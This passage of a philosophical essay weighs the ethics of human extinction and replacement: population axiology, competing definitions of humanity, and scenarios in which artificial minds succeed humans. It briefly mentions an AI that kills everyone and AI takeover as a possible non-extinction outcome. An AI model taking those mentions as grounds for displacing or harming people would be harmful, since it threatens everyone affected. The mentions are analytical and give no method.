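| A | 3 | 2 | 5 | Never exists | 10 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 13 |

On the total view, C is best and A is worst. Suppose instead that adding a person at any level from 1 to 4 is neutral. Neutral here can't mean that the addition leaves the outcome exactly as good as before. If it did, B and (3, 2, 5, 4) would each be as good as A, and therefore as good as each other. But (3, 2, 5, 4) is better than B, because the fourth person is better off and nobody is worse off.

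"Neutral" must therefore mean neither better nor worse, without being equally good. Broome compares it to the choice facing Sartre's student, who could stay in France with his mother or leave to fight for the Free French. Perhaps neither option was better, though they were not equally good either. But this reading leads to trouble as well:

1. B is not worse than A, because it only adds a person in the neutral range.
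2. C is better than B. The same people exist in both, and the fourth gains 3 while the third loses only 1.
3. So C is not worse than A. If it were, B would be worse still, which contradicts the first step.
4. But C differs from A in one bad way, the third person's loss, and one neutral way, the fourth person's existence. Something bad plus something neutral ought to be bad.

Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because a neutral addition can cancel out something bad. He gives the example of global warming, which he expects to kill tens of millions of people. It will also affect the number of births for centuries. If those changes in population are neutral in the greedy way, they could cancel the badness of the deaths, and we could no longer say that global warming is bad on balance. Broome finds this absurd and gives up the neutral range. He concludes that at most one level of well-being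 can be neutral, and that adding anyone above it makes the world better.

Greediness matters for replaceability because people often appeal to neutrality to deny that new lives can make up for deaths. If neutrality is greedy, new lives can cancel the badness of those deaths anyway.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, discusses the objection, and his conditional reasons suggest a reply. These are reasons for choosing between options, so we need not begin by ranking whole populations. Between A and C, the third person's loss is a reason to choose A, and the fourth person's happiness does not offset it because it is no reason to choose C. Between B and C, the fourth person exists either way, so her gain counts and we should choose C. Between A and B, we have no reason to prefer either.

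No ranking by goodness could match these verdicts, because if A were better than C and C better than B, A would have to be better than B. Anyone who gives this reply must therefore accept that whether we may choose B depends on what else is available. We may choose B if A is the only alternative, but not if C is available too, because the fourth person would then get 1 when she could have had 4. Broome himself allows that neutrality might still be true as a claim about our responsibilities. A couple may do nothing wrong by remaining childless even if their child would have made the world better.

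### The victims of Turnover

Suppose that after the killings in Turnover, the new humans and their descendants have as much well-being in total as people would have had without the killings. Someone who thinks that persons are replaceable can call the deaths an enormous loss while the embryos are still frozen. But once equally good lives have followed, she cannot count the deaths as a lasting loss to the world, since on her view the later lives have made up for it. She may still condemn the killers, if she also accepts a constraint on killing, and like Chappell she may mourn each victim separately.

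On McMahan's view, replacing the victims with an equal number of equally good lives would still leave a loss, because the victims' interests in living on count for more than the same amount of good in new lives. If the victims died from a virus, a large enough new population might outweigh that loss. On Frick's account, no number of new lives can offset the deaths, because our reasons to care about the victims' futures came from the victims themselves.

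## What counts as the survival of humanity

Hardly anyone would say that humanity ends in Turnover, where new humans follow the dead. But people disagree about Killing and replacement, where the successors are not human, partly because they mean different things by "humanity". Torres (2025) warns in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that different meanings of "human extinction" can lead to conflicting conclusions about which future would be best. Two people who both want humanity to survive might take opposite sides on Handover.

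### Four definitions

The simplest definition of humanity is the species Homo sapiens. Under this definition, Handover and Conversion both count as extinction, and so does Merger unless living human bodies carry the joined mind.

Finneron-Burns compares humanity in this sense to a forest. We can preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza without making another one, but trees die, so we have to keep planting new ones to preserve a forest. The species, like a forest, can survive without any particular member.

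Bostrom defines humanity more broadly, as Earth-originating intelligent life. He sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. He thinks that if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. On his definition, humanity survives Handover, Conversion and Merger, as long as the remaining beings are intelligent as well as conscious.

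This definition seems too broad. The blog post *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that if humans died out and another intelligent species later evolved on Earth, that species would also be Earth-originating intelligent life. Childless ending might then not be the end of humanity if, say, birds evolved enough intelligence over the next ten million years. Bostrom himself has written that the fate of such a species would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Torres's paperclip-making AI is also intelligent and comes from Earth, so humanity would "survive" even if the AI killed everyone. Bostrom could still call that an existential catastrophe, because he uses the term both for extinction and for the permanent and drastic loss of the potential for desirable development.

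In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use "human" for Homo sapiens and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including descendants that are another species or not biological. A being has moral status if it or its interests matter morally in their own right. This definition excludes clever birds, because they do not descend from us. It also excludes a paperclip-making AI that has no experiences, if moral status requires experiences. Ord's definition is similar but includes any new kinds of "moral agents" that we give rise to. Moral agency requires the ability to respond to moral reasons, which a newborn baby does not yet have, although it has moral status. Successors who lived in permanent bliss and never had a moral thought might therefore count as human for Greaves and MacAskill but not for Ord.

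Under Greaves and MacAskill's definition, humanity survives Handover if the successors matter as much as we do and count as our descendants. Artificial minds that people had built and taught presumably would count as descendants. Humanity also survives Conversion, and it survives Merger if the one remaining mind matters at least as much as a human being, since the definition sets no minimum number of minds.

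The choice between these definitions greatly affects how many humans the future might contain. Greaves and MacAskill cite estimates that a civilisation spread across the Milky Way would include about 10³⁶ future lives if minds have to be biological and 10⁴⁵ if they can be digital. On the species definition, almost none of those 10⁴⁵ lives would be human. Greaves and MacAskill also discuss AI takeover under non-extinction outcomes, even though the AI might eliminate human beings, because the number of future beings whose lives matter could still be vast.

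Finneron-Burns defines humanity much more narrowly, as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". Handover and Conversion both end humanity on this definition, because they leave no human bodies, however well the machines think and live. Merger ends it too if the joined mind runs on machines. If the mind runs on living bodies, the answer is less clear, because Finneron-Burns counts social relationships as part of flourishing, and a mind alone in the world can't have any.

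| Definition of humanity | Does Handover end it? | Does Conversion end it? | Does Merger end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homo sapiens | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless living human bodies carry the mind |
| Earth-originating intelligent life | No | No | No |
| Homo sapiens and descendants of comparable moral status | No | No | No, if the one mind has that status |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Yes | Yes | Yes on machines, perhaps also in living bodies |

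A column for Killing and replacement would match the Handover column, because all four definitions concern who exists afterwards, not how the earlier people died. So on the two middle definitions, humanity can survive an event that kills every human being.

### Finneron-Burns's tests

Finneron-Burns reaches her definition by way of three scenarios in which Homo sapiens survives but humanity, she thinks, does not.

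In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves a few people, perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but are too few to ever rebuild the population. A total utilitarian would prefer a few happy lives to none. Finneron-Burns suspects that most of us would ask what the point was, and doubts that people who worry about extinction would be reassured to hear that a few happy people had survived.

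In the scenario called The Stupid Virus, an infection removes everyone's ability to reason. People go on living and having children, but they can no longer use complex language, make art or discover anything. Parfit described people who care less about the sum of happiness than about science, the arts and progress towards a just world. Finneron-Burns points out that such people should think this outcome no better than extinction, because it destroys everything they wanted humanity to survive for.

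In the Hell on Earth scenario, every human life is wretched, whether because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns thinks extinction might even be good in this case, because it would end the suffering and prevent more.

These scenarios show that we want more from the future than our species' survival, but they don't clearly show that humanity would be over. If the tyranny in Hell on Earth fell after a century and life became good again, we would say that humanity had come through a terrible time, not that it had been extinct for a hundred years and come back. Finneron-Burns herself asks whether Frick, who also gives flourishing an important role, thinks that humanity without flourishing would end or only lose its value. The second answer seems better for Hell on Earth, and probably for Last Man Standing. Her case is stronger for The Stupid Virus, at least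 if the damage is permanent and every later generation inherits it, because those descendants would have our bodies but live much as other animals do.

We can describe all three disasters without broadening the meaning of "extinction". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats biological survival, the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and human influence over the future as three separate dimensions. The virus leaves biological survival intact and destroys the other two. A world government that made everyone miserable might leave the first two intact, so these dimensions don't cover everything. But they are better than a single word for every kind of ruin.

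The last part of Finneron-Burns's definition, the human body, is the most contentious. She considers a future in which uploads or conscious AIs reason, make discoveries, feel emotions and live longer and more comfortably than we do. Bostrom and Ord could accept these machines as part of humanity, but Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity would have ended. She also concludes that intelligent life continuing without humans is no better than human extinction.

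She recognises that this requires explaining why bodies matter, and appeals to Bernard Williams's idea that something can matter to us even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe. We feel kinship with our own kind, so it matters to us that humans are the ones who do these things. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* (2025), objects that we would need a sufficiently strong reason why this kinship should matter before we could rationally choose a policy because of it.

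Even if our loyalty to human beings needs no further justification, it doesn't establish everything Finneron-Burns wants it to. It would explain why we would be sorry to see human bodies disappear, but someone can be sorry about that and still think a world of happy, curious uploads is better than a world with no one in it.

### Frick's vanishing generations

In Frick's world, each generation vanishes before the next is born, and no generation knows of any earlier one. Machines could, for example, raise each new generation from stored embryos and hide all trace of the last. Finneron-Burns suggests that people in this world lack a connection to those who came before and will come after them, and knowledge of what those others have done or will do.

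Her own definition doesn't capture this loss, however. The people in each generation have human bodies and can reason. They could write songs, live happily and work out geometry, unaware that a thousand earlier generations had already worked it out. Humanity therefore survives on her definition, unless "culture" must be something one generation hands to the next. It also survives on the other three, at least if growing from a stored embryo makes someone a descendant.

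The definitions all miss the problem because they describe only what must exist at a given time for there to be humanity at that time. Frick's world meets that condition in every generation, but it lacks a link between one time and another. Similarly, we can say what a person is without saying what makes a woman of eighty the same person as a girl of eight.

It seems fair to say that Frick's world contains a thousand short humanities instead of one long one, because nobody in it can ever continue what anyone else began. This makes no sense on the species definition. As Finneron-Burns notes, if humanity is just all the humans there are, even groups living independently on different planets would make up one humanity.

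### Sauchelli on what we are

Sauchelli thinks the debate about extinction needs an account of what each of us fundamentally is. He assumes that "humanity", "we" and "us" refer to the same beings, since we care about humanity's survival partly because it is *our* survival. He then considers animalism, the theory that each of us is a living organism, and the psychological approach, the theory that each of us is a mind or self, which lasts as long as there is enough psychological continuity.

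If we are organisms, as animalists hold, then a non-biological machine cannot be one of us, however intelligent it is. But suppose environmental damage leads our descendants to evolve into a new species that still speaks some of our languages, enjoys our books and improves on our technology. An animalist who says that we are essentially members of Homo sapiens would have to call that our extinction, and many people would not. Sauchelli therefore considers a wider version of animalism, on which "we" are members of Homo sapiens or of any biological species properly related to it. The relation could include culture as well as ancestry. He is unsure whether such an open-ended property can define what we fundamentally are.

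The wider version also applies to another of Sauchelli's cases, in which the environment suddenly deteriorates and people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with non-biological parts, though they may later decide to return to biological bodies. Sauchelli argues that the old organisms would not persist through so large a change, so an animalist would have to call even a successful procedure our extinction. He suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree, in which case they should prefer the psychological approach.

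On that approach, whether a machine could be one of us depends on what minds require. If minds like ours need a biological brain, digital machines are excluded. If what matters is how a mind functions, an AI with the right sort of consciousness and mental continuity could be one of us, perhaps one of what Sauchelli calls "our exceptionally gifted brethren". Sauchelli himself isn't convinced that our kind of consciousness can occur in a digital system. He adds that AIs might still deserve moral concern, as some animals do without being part of humanity.

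Sauchelli also argues from the psychological approach that if we can't survive without continuity of memory, an event that cut everyone off from their memories could be an existential risk, even if every human organism stayed alive.

But that event might end every one of us without ending humanity. Suppose a gas erases everybody's memories, plans and character but leaves them healthy and able to learn. On the psychological approach, everyone who was alive before the gas has ceased to exist, and new people begin life in the same bodies. If machines teach these new people to read, they can take over the libraries and learn who came before them. This case is the same as Turnover, which humanity survives, except that the new people start in existing bodies instead of growing from stored embryos.

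Sauchelli's argument obscures this possibility because he takes "us" to be just the sum of the people alive today. They will all be gone in 120 years whatever happens. If humanity can outlast them, it must include people not yet born, who can't belong to it by being identical with anyone alive today.

A theory of what each of us fundamentally is does not settle whether the successors in Handover are part of humanity, because beings could be the same kind of thing as we are without belonging to "us". If we are fundamentally minds, for example, intelligent aliens on a distant planet may be the same kind of thing, but their flourishing would not be humanity's survival. Similarly, an orchestra's players may all be organisms, but other organisms don't belong to the orchestra just because they are organisms too.

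It matters much more in Conversion. If the psychological approach is correct and a mind can leave biology behind, the converted beings are the same people who were once members of Homo sapiens. The species would have no members left, but all of its last members would still exist, and it would be misleading to call this the end of humanity without saying so.

### Morton's analogy

In *Should we Colonize Other Planets?* (2018), the philosopher Adam Morton calls the question of what we should care about in our descendants "rather analogous to issues of personal identity". He recommends that we treat the end of the human race as we treat our own deaths, as sad but inevitable, and that we care more about the future of intelligent beings than about preserving our species.

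Morton develops the analogy in a post for the Canadian Philosophical Association. He starts from an idea he associates with Parfit, that what should matter to you is whether some later person is continuous with you in various ways and furthers your interests, not whether that person is literally you. If a later person had your body but none of your point of view, and wanted nothing that you care about, you would have no special reason to look after them. Morton applies the same reasoning to the species. He thinks our two core reasons to help future humans are that they will see the world much as we do and that they will identify with us as we identify with them.

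Neither reason applies to all possible descendants. Morton imagines future humans who torture children as an art form and consider us too primitive to count as their own kind. Their rival is a species that does not descend from us but supports what we care about most. Morton thinks that if we could help the rival now against our descendants, we should.

He doesn't require our successors to agree with us about everything, since beings who had thought more deeply than we have would probably reject some of our values. We might still recognise their values as developments of ours, and if so, he thinks we should make sacrifices to leave them a suitable planet. He considers such questions more real than the puzzles about personal identity that inspired them, because he expects creatures as different from us as we are from the Australopithecines, apelike hominins of several million years ago, to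 exist within a couple of centuries.

Morton's example gives a good reason to help the rival species, but it doesn't show that humanity would survive in that species. Suppose a stranger in another country happens to share your character and ambitions. You might leave her your money, but you wouldn't live on in her after your death, because nothing about her comes from you. The rival species is like the stranger. The artificial minds in Handover are different, because they could have learned their values from the last humans. So Morton's analogy gives more support for counting them as a continuation of humanity than for counting the rivals as one.

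A species' point of view is also harder to identify than a person's. Humans today disagree about religion, freedom and how to treat animals. If one future population kept half of these values and a second kept the other half, each could claim to be humanity's true continuation.

Mogensen adds that the right definition of "human" depends on why we want humanity to survive. Someone who wants to conserve something valuable will ask how similar future beings are to us in mind and body. Someone who cares about the values that will govern the future may not mind if our descendants become alien, as long as they do so for the right reasons. Mogensen suggests that such a person might ask whether each transition between us and them could be ratified. This fits Morton's talk of "developments", but each of a hundred generations might have good reason to approve of the next one's small revisions, and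 the hundredth might still horrify the first. Personal survival raises the same difficulty. Psychological continuity requires only overlapping chains of psychological connections, so an old man may be continuous with the boy he once was and yet have almost nothing in common with him.

The analogy between a person's survival and humanity's is weakest on experience. When a woman asks whether she will survive an operation, she wants to know whether she will wake up. She would not be satisfied to hear that someone else with her values will. Parfit might tell her that this matters less than she thinks, but she is at least asking about a stream of experience that she is having now. Humanity consists of billions of people with separate streams of experience, so its survival can't be the continuation of a single stream.

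Humanity therefore continues from one century to the next through relations between different individuals, such as descent, teaching and shared aims. These relations can hold even though every individual's experience ends, as happens gradually when one generation succeeds another and all at once in Turnover. The reverse is also possible. Suppose the people in Conversion live for ten thousand years, each always remembering the year before, and slowly abandon everything they once valued until they would despise their former selves. By Morton's standard, humanity may have ended even though nobody has died.

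## What the end of humanity adds to the deaths

Humanity can outlast everyone now alive, as it does in Turnover, so its end may be a loss on top of their deaths. The journalist Jonathan Schell called this loss a "second death" in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), and imagined two catastrophes to distinguish it from individual deaths. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive and may one day restore the population. In the other, a substance sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so the species dies out without anyone dying early.

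Two years later, in *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody doubts that peace is the best outcome and the death of everyone the worst. Parfit thought that killing the last 1% makes a far greater difference than killing the first 99%, though he expected most people to think the opposite. According to The Psychologist, his reasoning was that even a tiny fraction of humanity could keep civilisation going for millions of years.

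### The lives that would never begin

The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*, estimated how many people those millions of years might contain. He assumed that the population stays constant, that people live for about 100 years, and that humanity lasts for ten million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. His total implies a population of 5 billion:

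(10,000,000 years ÷ 100 years per life) × 5 billion people = 500 trillion people

Future people would therefore outnumber the living by 100,000 to one. Sagan gives a ratio of a million to one because he compares extinction with wars that kill hundreds of millions of people rather than with the death of everyone alive.

Suppose Parfit's wars take place in Sagan's world. The 99% war kills 4.95 billion people. The war that kills everyone causes only 50 million more deaths, but it also prevents 500 trillion lives. The 99% war would prevent some lives too, while the population recovered. But even if the world stayed almost empty for a thousand years, that war would prevent about 50 billion lives, one ten-thousandth as many as extinction.

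Parfit's conclusion is therefore hard to reject if lives that never begin count at all. On these figures, rejecting it means giving each one less than about a hundred-thousandth of the weight of an early death. A shorter future wouldn't change much, because even if humanity had only 100,000 years left, future people would outnumber the living by a thousand to one.

### Testing Parfit's prediction

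Parfit was right about what most people think. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 1,251 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. Only 23% of them chose the the step from 80% to 100%.

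The researchers randomly assigned other participants to different versions. One replaced the human victims with zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth, the utopian version, described a future without war, crime or sadness if humanity survived. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also tried the basic and utopian versions on 196 Oxford students and on 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the percentage of participants who thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater, counting only those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

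| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and neglect the long term. The effect of the reminder supports this, but half the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed with Parfit after reading it. Some of them may have thought about future people and decided that the absence of those people matters less than the deaths. The sterility result is weaker evidence, because the effect was not statistically significant in the US sample and because sterility also harms living people who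 want children. The utopian version also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from the happiness of the future.

The two later samples of the public and students are the researchers' own replications, and no independent team appears to have repeated the comparison. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked the simpler question of whether extinction within the next century would be bad. Between 66% and 70% of participants in two US samples and one Chinese sample said it would, somewhat fewer than the 78% of Americans who called extinction bad in the 2019 research. Participants mostly pictured a painful catastrophe, but on average they considered extinction bad even without suffering. The reasons they endorsed most strongly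 included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations.

### Equivalence views

Philosophers who hold an equivalence view have considered the long term and still think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths. Narveson, who is neutral about making happy people, sees nothing bad in everyone freely choosing not to have children, and concludes that we have no obligation to keep humanity going.

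Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion about wrongness from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On this theory, roughly, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People who will never exist can't reject anything. So if a principle allows extinction and harms no living person's interests against their will, nobody has grounds to reject it, and letting humanity end is not wrong. This argument is about what we may do, not how good the result is, so a contractualist could think that the last couple on Earth are free to remain childless and still be sorry if they do.

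For Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, "extinction" just marks the upper limit on how many people a catastrophe can kill. Catastrophe is still grave on this view because it has the highest possible death toll, and Torres argues that dying out can also cause a special kind of suffering. People often console each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world, but people facing extinction couldn't truthfully say this. An equivalence theorist can therefore agree with Parfit that killing the last 1% is worse than their share of the deaths would suggest, because the dying may know that nobody will follow them.

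But none of this applies to Childless ending, where the last people live as well as they would have anyway. An equivalence theorist has to say that nothing bad happens in that case, and that Handover is no better, since it spares nobody an early death. This is the main reason to look for a further loss.

### Future well-being

On the total view, the missing lives are themselves the loss, if they would have been good. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted what this implies for Childless ending. He saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

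The obvious objection is that nobody suffers this loss. McMahan would still give missing lives some weight, though less than existing people's lives. With 500 trillion lives at stake, even a very small weight for each adds up to an overwhelming total. If missing lives counted in full, reducing the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 would be worth about 5 billion lives, roughly the number of people in Sagan's world. Someone who finds that absurd has to reject either simply multiplying the number of lives by the change in risk or the idea that missing lives matter.

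The argument also depends on the future being good, and Handfield points out that it won't always be. In about five billion years the Sun will swell and engulf the Earth, and even if people have moved to other stars, the universe will eventually become too cold and dark for life. Once all later generations would be wretched, concern for their well-being becomes a reason to stop having children.

Successors would prevent this loss entirely if they were as numerous and happy as future humans would have been. On the total view, Childless ending is therefore a disaster, while Handover could be as good as the ordinary succession of generations.

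### Humanity's final value

Frick thinks we have reason to keep humanity going, even though he doesn't think the prospect of a happy life is a reason to create it. In his view, humanity is valuable for its own sake, and the appropriate response to that value is to try to sustain humanity. He compares it to great works of art, natural wonders and cultures. He accepts that this reason would presumably lapse or be outweighed if our descendants' lives were not worth living.

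James Lenman had already raised a difficulty for views like this in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), using the example of rhinos. It may be good that the world contains them, but they will die out eventually whatever we do. If we consider the whole history of the universe at once, it is hard to see why they should die out later rather than sooner. Handfield makes a similar point by imagining two histories of humanity with the same number of people and equally good lives. In one, a population the size of New York City lasts for a fairly short time, and in the other, one the size of Swindon, a much smaller English town, lasts far longer. He sees no reason to prefer the longer history.

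Frick replies that Lenman misunderstands what it is to value something. Lenman assumes that humanity's value gives us a reason to preserve it only if a longer human history makes the universe better. But we often have reason to preserve valuable things without wanting as much of them as possible. Someone who values a friendship has reason to keep it going without thinking that each extra year of friendship makes the world better. We can have reason to protect the rhinos that exist without wishing there had been rhinos in the Jurassic.

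This also seems a good reply to Handfield's example. When we compare his two histories from outside, it may be that neither is better. But we are choosing from within history, where humanity already exists, and if humanity is valuable, we may have a reason to preserve it that an outside observer would lack.

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, asks how this value combines with the welfare of future people. He imagines a future in which every life is slightly too bad to be worth living, then changes the lives one at a time until all of them are barely worth living. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 lives, each worth −1 or +1. With 49 good lives and 51 bad ones, the total is −2. If humanity's survival adds a further 10 units, survival is better than extinction, even though most people have lives that are not worth living.

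Fanciullo thinks it implausible that humanity's own value could make up for bad lives in this way. Frick could reply that humanity's survival has value only if people's lives are good enough, but Fanciullo argues that any such restriction would be arbitrary. He concludes that future welfare alone gives us reason to prevent extinction.

A defender of final value could accept that it is sometimes decisive, since a value that never made a difference would hardly be worth believing in. But it is troubling that some people would have lives not worth living so that humanity can go on. Still, Fanciullo's alternative has the difficulties of relying on future well-being alone, including the huge numbers involved.

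Whether successors would prevent the loss depends on what is valuable for its own sake. If it is Homo sapiens, successors can't prevent the loss. If it is a community of beings who reason, make art and hand down what they know, successors who inherited our culture might continue it. On Frick's approach, being equally valuable wouldn't be enough, just as a new masterpiece doesn't undo the loss of an old one. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a general reason to conserve particular valuable things.

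Others emphasise that human beings can act for moral reasons, and may be the only creatures in the universe who can. Successors who were moral agents would also keep moral agency from disappearing. Aliens in a distant galaxy might do so too, which suggests that its disappearance can't be all we mind about in our own extinction.

### What living people lose

Scheffler thinks that extinction threatens the value of what we do now, and he doubts that a last generation could live contentedly. A scientist may spend her career on a disease that she doesn't expect anyone to cure in her lifetime. If nobody will be alive to continue the work, it may no longer seem worth doing. Scheffler thinks this applies much more widely, and that we need humanity to have a future to go on thinking that things matter. Lenman compares the dismay people would feel to that of a couple who plan to raise children and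 then discover that they can't.

If people are harmed only by losing confidence in the future, a comforting lie would prevent the harm, and an equivalence theorist can count their distress as part of the suffering. But Handfield takes seriously the possibility that what matters is actually having a future, in which case a lie wouldn't help.

Humanity will certainly end some day, which is a difficulty for Scheffler. If the last generation's activities lose their value because nobody continues them, the generation before can't rely on the last one to give value to theirs, and the loss might spread backwards to us. The philosopher Mark Johnston asked whether this makes life a Ponzi scheme. Handfield avoids the problem by assuming that our projects need people to pursue them for a substantial time after our deaths, but not for ever. On this assumption, if philosophers gave up philosophy next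 year, it would be a greater blow to a philosopher who has just died than to Plato.

Handfield represents the well-being of the generations in a simple formula:

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)

Here n is the total number of generations, and wᵢ(n) is the well-being of generation i. The private goods pᵢ are those the generation produces and enjoys itself, and the shared goods sᵢ(n) come from later generations who carry on its projects.

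Suppose each generation has 70 units of private goods and gains 10 units from each of the next three generations, but nothing from later ones. A generation with at least three successors has 100 units. The last generation has 70, the one before it 80 and the one before that 90, so together they fall short of 100 each by a total of 30 + 20 + 10 = 60 units. If the last generation has children after all, it and the two generations before it gain 10 units each. But the children are then the last generation and fall short by 30, so the total shortfall is still 60.

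From an impersonal point of view, then, it makes no obvious difference when this misfortune happens, as Lenman said. But the people who are about to be the last generation always have a reason to postpone it. The children have no opposing complaint, because they would never have existed without the postponement. Handfield concludes that the main reasons to prolong humanity's existence belong to its final generations rather than to all human beings equally.

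These reasons could lead to tragedy. If the children faced such terrible conditions that their private goods were −50, the three older generations would still gain 30 units in total by having them, and so would have a strong reason of their own to make the world worse. Handfield thinks that humans will almost certainly face this conflict if they survive long enough, and that it may then take great moral courage to stop having children.

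But Handfield also accepts, for the sake of argument, that adding people with sufficiently good lives makes the world better. If Sagan's estimate is even roughly right, the loss of those future lives could easily outweigh everything the last few generations stand to lose. Handfield's ranking of the reasons is convincing only if lives that never begin count for very little.

Handfield thinks cultural continuity matters rather than biology, so successors could supply the shared goods. We would gain nothing if unrelated aliens happened to achieve what we had hoped our descendants would. But if the artificial minds in Handover learned from the last humans and continued their work, they could help the last generation's projects as much as grandchildren could. Nobody does this in Childless ending, so the last people avoid the loss only because the case is defined that way.

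### Unfinished business

Some projects, such as completing a scientific theory of the universe or ending war, belong to humanity as a whole and may take many more centuries. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that we also owe something to the dead. In Fanciullo's account of their view, past people made grave sacrifices for future generations, and we would wrong those past people by not ensuring that future generations exist and have lives worth living.

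Lenman doubts that human history has a shape that would make an early end tragic. Whether today belongs to humanity's childhood or its old age depends on how long humanity lasts. Handfield adds that progress seems good because of how much people achieve, not how long they take. Once they could achieve nothing higher, the wish for progress would give them no reason to continue. It might even give them a reason to stop before a decline, just as the philosopher Thomas Hurka suggests that Muhammad Ali's career would have been better without his last fights.

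The debt to the dead is also less demanding than it first appears. A woman who went hungry to feed her children did not necessarily want them to have children of their own, so they don't betray her by having none.

Paintings and buildings will decay when nobody looks after them, and this may be part of what is lost. Handfield tests this idea by imagining a meteorite that will kill everyone. In one version, it also destroys every work of art. In the other, the contents of the Uffizi Gallery survive for some years with nobody to see them, but one person suffers a brief, intense pain, like a hard kick in the shins, before dying. Handfield can't believe that saving the paintings would be worth even that pain. The example is persuasive about paintings without viewers, but it doesn't show that a living tradition of painting matters so little.

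Machine successors could finish our physics and look after the Uffizi, but they couldn't finish every human project. People who hoped that human beings would learn to live in peace would hardly think machines had fulfilled that hope by living peacefully after us.

### Mortality risk and extinction risk

An economic model shows precisely how a person's death differs from humanity's extinction for someone who cares about her descendants. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how much people should discount the future when they might not live to see it. In each period, humanity goes extinct with probability M. If it survives, each person dies with probability m.

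A purely selfish person multiplies the value of consumption one period ahead by her chance of being alive to enjoy it, (1 − M)(1 − m), where M is the risk of human extinction and m is her risk of dying from other causes. The two risks affect her in exactly the same way. But if she cares about her whole family line, births can replace deaths. With a birth rate of b, the factor becomes (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b), which equals 1 − M if births exactly balance deaths.

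Suppose M is 1% and m is 2%. The selfish person's factor is 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.97, and the balanced family's is 0.99. If m doubles and births rise to match, the family's factor doesn't change. But no birth rate can make up for extinction, which ends every family at once. Growiec and Prettner also consider a version based on the survival of a person's genes instead of her family's consumption. Reproduction then offsets mortality only partly, because a child inherits half of each parent's genes.

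Paradoxically, people who come to think extinction is more likely should care less about the distant future, and so have less incentive to invest in preventing extinction. In the balanced family, a benefit of 100 units fifty periods from now is worth about 95 today if M is 0.1%, but only 36 if M is 2%. The exception is an investment that people expect to reduce M.

The model explains behaviour, but it doesn't show that extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. In the model, reproduction offsets mortality only because a descendant's consumption is assumed to make up fully for one's own, which amounts to assuming that family members are replaceable. If someone regarded artificial successors as her descendants, the end of Homo sapiens in Handover would not necessarily end her line.

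### Whether being extinct would be better

Some philosophers think that humanity's absence would be an improvement. David Benatar bases his argument for this on an asymmetry between pleasure and pain. If a person exists, her pain is bad and her pleasure is good. If she never exists, the absence of pain is good, even though nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage, so Benatar concludes that it would be better if no more people came into existence.

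This does not defend Catastrophe, because Benatar accepts extinction by dying out but not by killing. He even thinks the last generation might be so miserable that people could be justified in having a few more children to phase humanity out gradually.

The weak point in Benatar's argument is the asymmetry. If the absence of pleasure isn't bad when nobody exists to miss it, then the absence of pain shouldn't be good when nobody exists to enjoy the relief. Benatar can reply that the asymmetry explains why we should avoid having miserable children but needn't have happy ones. But Frick's conditional reasons also explain this, without implying that it would have been better if none of us had existed.

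In a 2021 essay, the philosopher Roger Crisp gives a more worrying argument that doesn't rely on the asymmetry. He imagines an asteroid that will destroy all life on Earth unless you deflect it. Borrowing a test from C. I. Lewis, he asks whether you would agree to live through every painful and pleasant experience that will occur if life continues. Crisp would not. He thinks it reasonable to believe that no amount of happiness could make up for an hour of torture by electric shock, and the future will probably contain many such hours. He claims only that extinction might be good.

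People who are comfortable probably do underestimate agony, as Crisp suggests. But his conclusion requires a sharp break in the scale of pain. If enough happiness can make up for a headache but no amount can make up for torture, then somewhere between them are two almost equally bad pains, and happiness can make up for only the milder one. This is hard to believe, though perhaps no harder than the claim that enough pleasant afternoons could make up for torture. Crisp's asteroid also kills the animals, which he thinks will vastly outnumber us. A childless ending leaves them alive, so his argument supports ending humanity less than it supports ending all sentient life.

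Successors would not console those who think extinction would be better because it ends suffering. If the beings in Handover can suffer, they would bring back much of the suffering that Childless ending would have eliminated.

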